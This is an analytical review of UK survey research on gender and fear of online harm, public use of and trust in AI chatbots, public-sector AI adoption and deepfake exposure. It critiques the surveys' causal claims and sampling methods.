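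The respondents' own accounts are better evidence for a causal effect. Of those with any fear of receiving harm, 59% of women and 41% of men said this fear made them less likely to share opinions. It would be odd to dismiss so many answers entirely, though people can be wrong about their own motives and the question presented fear as a possible cause.

The results for photos are harder to explain. Women were more likely than men to say fear made them share fewer photos (54% against 40%), yet women and men were equally comfortable sharing photos of themselves, their friends and their activities. Perhaps women would be more comfortable than men if they were less afraid, or perhaps what people say about the effects of fear doesn't reliably show how they feel about posting.

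Stevens and colleagues are inconsistent about causation. They write in their abstract that fear of trolling "significantly decreases" comfort with expressing opinions, but in their discussion they call a causal role "plausible" and recommend further research. The 2026 abstract more accurately refers to "associations" between fear and comfort, but then concludes that online harms place "participation constraints on women".

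Later surveys provide stronger evidence of a gap between men and women than of fear as its cause. Statista's *Women Less Likely To Talk About Politics Online* (2025) found women more hesitant than men in all 21 countries polled, with gaps from 3 percentage points in Finland to 10 in Mexico. According to Lacroix of City St George's, University of London, a UN Women report on 641 women in public life, including journalists and activists, found that online hostility pushes them to censor themselves. These women are far more visible than the average user, and the report includes no men for comparison, so it provides little evidence about the gap in the general population. Horizon's *The impact of online misogyny and sexism on participation and wellbeing* (2026) cites the 23% and 40% figures to argue that fear of harm drives women out of online life.

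Experiments could separate fear from other explanations. *Do Sexist Comments Hinder Participation in Online Political Discussions?* sets out a design that compares people who read sexist comments with people who read benign ones. It predicts that the sexist comments will make women less likely to join the discussion, and will put off women more than men. In another experiment, described by The Society Pages, Zhaodi Chen and Junghun Han asked people to imagine posting their views on social distancing, to test whether dislikes and deleted comments discourage women. Both designs look at reactions to a particular discussion, whereas most of the fear in the Turing survey came from the media and may have built up over years.

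## Surveys of what the UK public does with AI and thinks of it

Enock's first survey about AI began in November 2022, two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. For her latest, published in July 2026, she and Margetts asked 2,002 UK adults how they used LLMs, how much they trusted them, and whether they expected more harm or more benefit from them. They called LLMs "AI chatbots" in the questionnaire and gave examples including ChatGPT, Google Gemini, Claude and Microsoft Copilot.

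### Practical tasks, personal support and role-play

The results on types of use are for regular users, meaning people who used a chatbot at least once a week. The table shows how many did each activity at least occasionally and the odds ratios for each group. A dash means no statistically significant difference.

| Activity | Regular users | Per extra ten years of age | Men (against everyone else) | Graduates (against non-graduates) |
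|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical tasks | 91% | 0.78 | – | 1.86 |
| Planning and brainstorming | 75% | 0.82 | – | 1.45 |
| Personal and emotional support | 31% | 0.74 | 0.68 | – |
| Deep and meaningful conversation | 25% | 0.84 | – | – |
| Role-play | 14% | 0.77 | 1.51 | – |

Among regular users, the odds of using a chatbot for personal support are 0.74 times as high for each extra decade of age, so a 65-year-old has about 0.3 times the odds of a 25-year-old (0.74⁴). Still, age, gender, education and politics together are poor predictors of what any one person does. The models' pseudo-R² values, a rough measure of how much they improve on a guess from the overall average, range from 0.01 to 0.04, where 1 would be a perfect prediction.

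"Personal and emotional support" is also a broad category. The questionnaire's examples were talking through relationship problems and asking for help with important decisions, so someone who asked a chatbot which job offer to accept could reasonably have said yes. The Oxford Internet Institute headlined its press release with the claim that UK adults "increasingly" seek emotional support from AI, but a single survey can't show an increase. Enock and Margetts call their results a baseline for measuring later changes.

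About 20% of respondents had used an AI companion, a chatbot designed for emotional support, friendship and conversation, on a platform such as Replika or Character.AI. Of these users, 31% had tried one only once or twice, and 44% (about 9% of all respondents) used one at least weekly.

Most regular users said their interactions with chatbots felt slightly (45%) or moderately (36%) human-like, and only 5% said they felt completely human-like. Nearly half thought of chatbots as having no gender. Few had done much to make chatbots seem more human. Most (87%) mainly used text replies, and 75% had not changed the tone settings.

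### Trust, enthusiasm and worry

Everyone answered the questions about trust, including people who had never used a chatbot. Each respondent rated six sources of information on two of six topics, chosen at random, so each topic had about 640 answers and a margin of error of about four percentage points.

Among respondents, 71% trusted LLMs at least somewhat for public services, 70% for climate change, 69% for legal matters, 67% for health and 63% for elections, but only 38% did for personal relationships. No more than 24% trusted LLMs "very much" on any topic.

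Respondents trusted experts, online search, and friends and family more than LLMs on every topic except climate change, where LLMs ranked above friends and family. They trusted LLMs more than newspapers and television, and much more than social media. The comparison with the news is hard to interpret because the survey grouped "newspapers and television" as one source, and people may trust the BBC but not a tabloid. Search is also no longer clearly separate from LLMs, because search engines now show AI-generated summaries.

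Of the respondents, 77% were enthusiastic about the possible benefits of chatbots and 70% were worried about the risks. These figures add up to 147%, so at least 47% of respondents were both. The average rating was 56.7 on a scale from 0 (more harms than benefits) to 100 (more benefits than harms).

Regular users scored about 19 points higher on this scale than other people, after adjusting for age, gender, education and politics. Men scored about 7 points higher than everyone else, nearly all of whom were women. Scores rose by 1.65 points with each decade of age and by about 1 point with each ten-point step to the right on a 100-point political scale. Education made no significant difference.

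Although women were more worried than men, men were significantly more likely to trust what LLMs told them on only one of the six topics, public services. Enock and Margetts suggest that women's caution reflects the disproportionate harm they suffer through technology, citing their own study of gender and online harm. That is possible, but the 2026 survey can't test it because it had no questions about experiences of harm.

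### Does use breed trust, or trust breed use?

Regular use was by far the strongest predictor of trust on all six topics, and of enthusiasm. People may come to trust chatbots because they find the answers useful, or people who already trust chatbots may use them more. Both could be true, and something else, such as confidence with technology or a job that involves a lot of writing, could encourage both use and trust. Each person answered only once, so the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

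The odds of trusting LLMs on personal relationships were about 3.5 times as high for regular users as for other people. This was close to the ratios for the other topics, although fewer than a third of regular users used chatbots for personal support. If trust came only from trying chatbots on a topic, the link between regular use and trust should be weaker for relationships, so a general attitude to the technology probably plays some part.

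According to Ipsos' *Generative AI and Audiences*, a study for the BBC, people now use generative AI much more than before but are also more concerned about over-reliance, authenticity and trust. Using AI could still make individuals less concerned, because news coverage could be raising everyone's concern at the same time.

Enock's current chatbot trial follows participants over time, but it mainly examines what they expect of other people, not whether they trust the chatbot.

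### The earlier surveys

Enock's first AI survey was a joint project between the Turing and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which the Nuffield Foundation set up to make sure that data and AI benefit society. The two institutes' *How do people feel about AI?* lists her as a co-author, along with Margetts and Miranda Cross from the Turing and five people from Ada Lovelace. She presented the key findings with Roshni Modhvadia of the Ada Lovelace Institute, according to the agenda in an event notice from MCTD, a Cambridge research centre (*How do people feel about AI?*, 2023). This was the longer survey that included the Turing team's three questions on online harm.

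Few people can explain what "AI" means, so the researchers asked 4,010 British adults about 17 specific uses, with a description of each. To keep the survey to about 20 minutes, each person answered questions on only nine. For 11 of the 17 uses, most people who were asked thought the use was beneficial. Detecting the risk of cancer had the highest share, at about nine in ten. People were most often concerned about driverless cars (72%) and autonomous weapons (71%).

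Nearly everyone liked the idea of using AI to detect cancer risk, but 56% worried that doctors would rely on it too heavily. When asked what would make them more comfortable with AI, 62% chose laws and regulations, and 59% chose a clear procedure for appealing to a human. People aged 18 to 24 were more likely than those over 55 to say that the companies developing AI should be responsible for safety (43% compared with 17%).

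A second wave in late 2024 covered eight uses of AI, now including LLMs. Enock was not one of its authors, and Modhvadia's slides on both waves, *How do people feel about AI?*, credit her only for the first. In the second wave, 72% said laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* warns that comparisons between the waves are only indicative because the two samples differed.

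In the second wave, men were again more positive than women about nearly every use of AI, so the gender gap in the 2026 results doesn't depend on Prolific. But people aged 65 and over were more likely than younger people to think that concerns about LLMs outweighed the benefits, whereas in Enock and Margetts's survey older people were slightly more positive. This may be because Enock and Margetts adjusted for regular use, which is less common among older people. Older people who join an online survey panel are also probably unusually keen on technology.

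#### Public services and medicine

In November 2023 the Turing team surveyed 938 people who worked in the NHS, schools, universities, social care and the emergency services. *Generative AI is already widespread in the Public Sector* (Bright, Enock and colleagues, 2024) reported that 45% knew of generative AI being used in their area of work and 22% used it themselves. Use ranged from 36% in universities to 11% in social care. Only 16% of respondents feared that AI would eventually replace their job.

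Of those who used generative AI, 61% trusted its output and 32% said their workplace had clear guidance. The abstract gives the 32% as a share of all respondents, but only the 209 users answered that question. Users were also more optimistic than non-users about AI in public services (86% compared with 72%), but as with the 2026 survey, this leaves cause and effect unclear.

The paper reports that NHS workers thought AI could cut the share of their time spent on bureaucracy from almost 50% to under 30%, saving about a day a week. This is a guess by staff, and only those who had already said AI could reduce the time were asked for an estimate.

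The researchers acknowledge two limits. The sample came from Prolific, and they did not know people's exact roles, so a "school" respondent might have been an IT technician.

Enock was also one of seven authors on a survey of UK doctors, led by Youmna Hashem and published in October 2024. According to its title, as Enock and Margetts cite it, one in four UK doctors were using artificial intelligence. This figure is not directly comparable with the 17% of NHS respondents who used generative AI a year earlier, because "artificial intelligence" covers more than generative AI and the NHS group was not limited to doctors.

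#### Deepfakes

A deepfake is a realistic image, video or audio recording made or altered with AI. *Behind the Deepfake* (Sippy, Enock and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 1,403 UK adults, taken a few weeks before the 2024 general election. About 90% were concerned about the spread of deepfakes, and 8% said they had created one. The 8% may include harmless uses, since the question counted swapping faces in a photo for fun.

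Half of respondents had seen a deepfake of a celebrity and 34% had seen one of a politician. Fewer had come across deepfake pornography (19%) or a scam that used a deepfake to impersonate someone they knew (9%). Women were significantly more afraid than men of becoming targets, although men reported seeing more of most kinds of deepfake.

To test people's memories, the survey showed respondents a list of political deepfakes that had really circulated, such as audio of Keir Starmer swearing at staff, mixed with others that the researchers had invented. On average, 9.1% said they had seen each real one and 3.5% said they had seen each invented one. Sippy and colleagues subtracted the second figure from the first and estimated true exposure at 5.7% (the figures are rounded). More than a third of the apparent exposure was therefore probably false memory or guesswork. Enock's other surveys of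 what people have seen online have no such check, so some of their figures may also be too high.

### How many people use chatbots?

In Enock and Margetts's survey, 92.7% of respondents had used an LLM at least once. The figure was 40% in the second Ada–Turing wave and 58% in the Ipsos survey. The differences could come from the surveys' dates, question wording or recruitment methods.

Two further surveys help to separate these explanations. One is Ofcom's *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026). For the other, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026) wrote to randomly selected addresses and received 30,698 usable responses, some on paper.

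| Survey | Fieldwork | Recruitment | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada Lovelace Institute | Oct–Nov 2024 | Probability panel | LLM, for at least one listed task | 40% |
| Ipsos | Apr–May 2025 | Online survey, ages 16–75 | Generative AI, ever | 58% |
| Ofcom | Sep–Nov 2025 | Online panels and face-to-face | AI tools, currently | 54% |
| DSIT | Nov 2025–Mar 2026 | Random addresses | Generative AI, last three months | 59% |
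| Enock and Margetts | Dec 2025 | Opt-in panel | AI chatbot, ever | 92.7% |

The surveys' dates explain part of the gap. Ipsos published its results in February 2026 but ran its survey in spring 2025, more than seven months before Enock and Margetts ran theirs. Across several countries, the share of people who had ever used a standalone generative AI tool rose from 40% to 61% in a year, according to the Reuters Institute's *Gen AI and News Report 2025*. At that pace, the Ada–Turing figure would have reached about 63% by December 2025 and the Ipsos figure about 71%, both still well below 92.7%.

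DSIT's survey ran at about the same time as Enock and Margetts's, so timing can't explain the 34-point gap between them. The difference in wording might explain some of it, because DSIT counted only use in the last three months. Excluding everyone in the Prolific sample who had used a chatbot only once or twice, or used one less than once a month, reduces the 92.7% to about 80%. This is probably a stricter test than DSIT's, but the result is still 21 points higher.

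The remaining explanation is recruitment. Graduates made up 59% of the Prolific sample, and DSIT found that 75% of graduates had used generative AI, compared with 48% of people with other qualifications and 19% of those with none. If DSIT's sample had included the same share of graduates, its overall figure would have risen from 59% to 64% at most, and even a sample made up entirely of graduates would have reached only 75%. Most of the rest of the gap therefore probably comes from something else about people who join Prolific, such as how much time they spend online. DSIT's figure may be off too, since only about 21% of adults at the selected addresses responded.

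Enock and Margetts respond to the recruitment problem by saying that their data show how LLM users typically engage with the models, not how many people use them. DSIT's findings support this fairly well for the ranking of activities, since DSIT also found that practical uses, such as writing documents, were far more common than emotional support.

DSIT's results match the size of Enock and Margetts's figures less well. Only 10% of the generative AI users in DSIT's online sample had used it for support with emotional or relationship issues in the last three months. Three-quarters of all the generative AI users in the sample used it weekly, so even if everyone in that 10% did, they would make up only 13% of weekly users, compared with Enock and Margetts's 31%. DSIT's narrower wording and three-month limit may explain much of the difference, but Prolific members may also use chatbots differently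 from other people.

The reply also doesn't cover the results on trust and attitudes, which describe the whole sample and not just users. About 68% of the Prolific sample used chatbots weekly, whereas DSIT's figures imply that about 44% of UK adults did. Adjusting for this difference with Enock and Margetts's estimates of the effect of regular use would lower the average attitude score from 56.7 to about 52. Trust in LLMs on elections would fall from 63% to roughly 56%. Enthusiasm would fall from 77% to about 69%, and worry would rise from 70% to about 74%, so slightly more people would be worried than enthusiastic. These rough calculations assume that regular users on Prolific think like regular users elsewhere, but they suggest that the UK public is less positive about chatbots than the report's headline figures indicate.

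### What the papers recommend

The public sector paper by Bright and colleagues makes the strongest recommendation, calling for public services to develop more systematic ways of taking advantage of generative AI. It also sees an opportunity to roll the technology out more widely, and suggests that unclear guidance and responsibility may be holding back its use. Most users said they lacked clear guidance, which is a good reason to provide it. The case for a wider rollout is weaker because it rests on users' own impressions of their productivity, and the survey did not measure the quality of their work.

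On deepfakes, Sippy and colleagues recommend media literacy programmes, better enforcement of the law and an easier way for people to report harmful ones and have them removed. They argue that removal matters especially because not every victim wants to pursue a criminal case. Among their respondents, 82% supported easier reporting and 87% wanted platforms to ban or suspend users who spread harmful deepfakes.

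Enock and Margetts mostly recommend more research into when chatbots add to the support people get from others and when they replace it, how children and teenagers use chatbots, and what people expect governments, regulators and companies to do about safety. They also want all groups to feel able to use LLMs safely, so that women in particular don't miss out on the benefits.

Their most direct advice is that users should know the limits of LLMs and be suitably cautious, because LLMs can give inaccurate or misleading answers. The survey didn't test how accurate chatbots are on any of the six topics, so it can't show whether people trust them too much. Trusting a chatbot "somewhat" about public services, for example, is reasonable only if it is right often enough.
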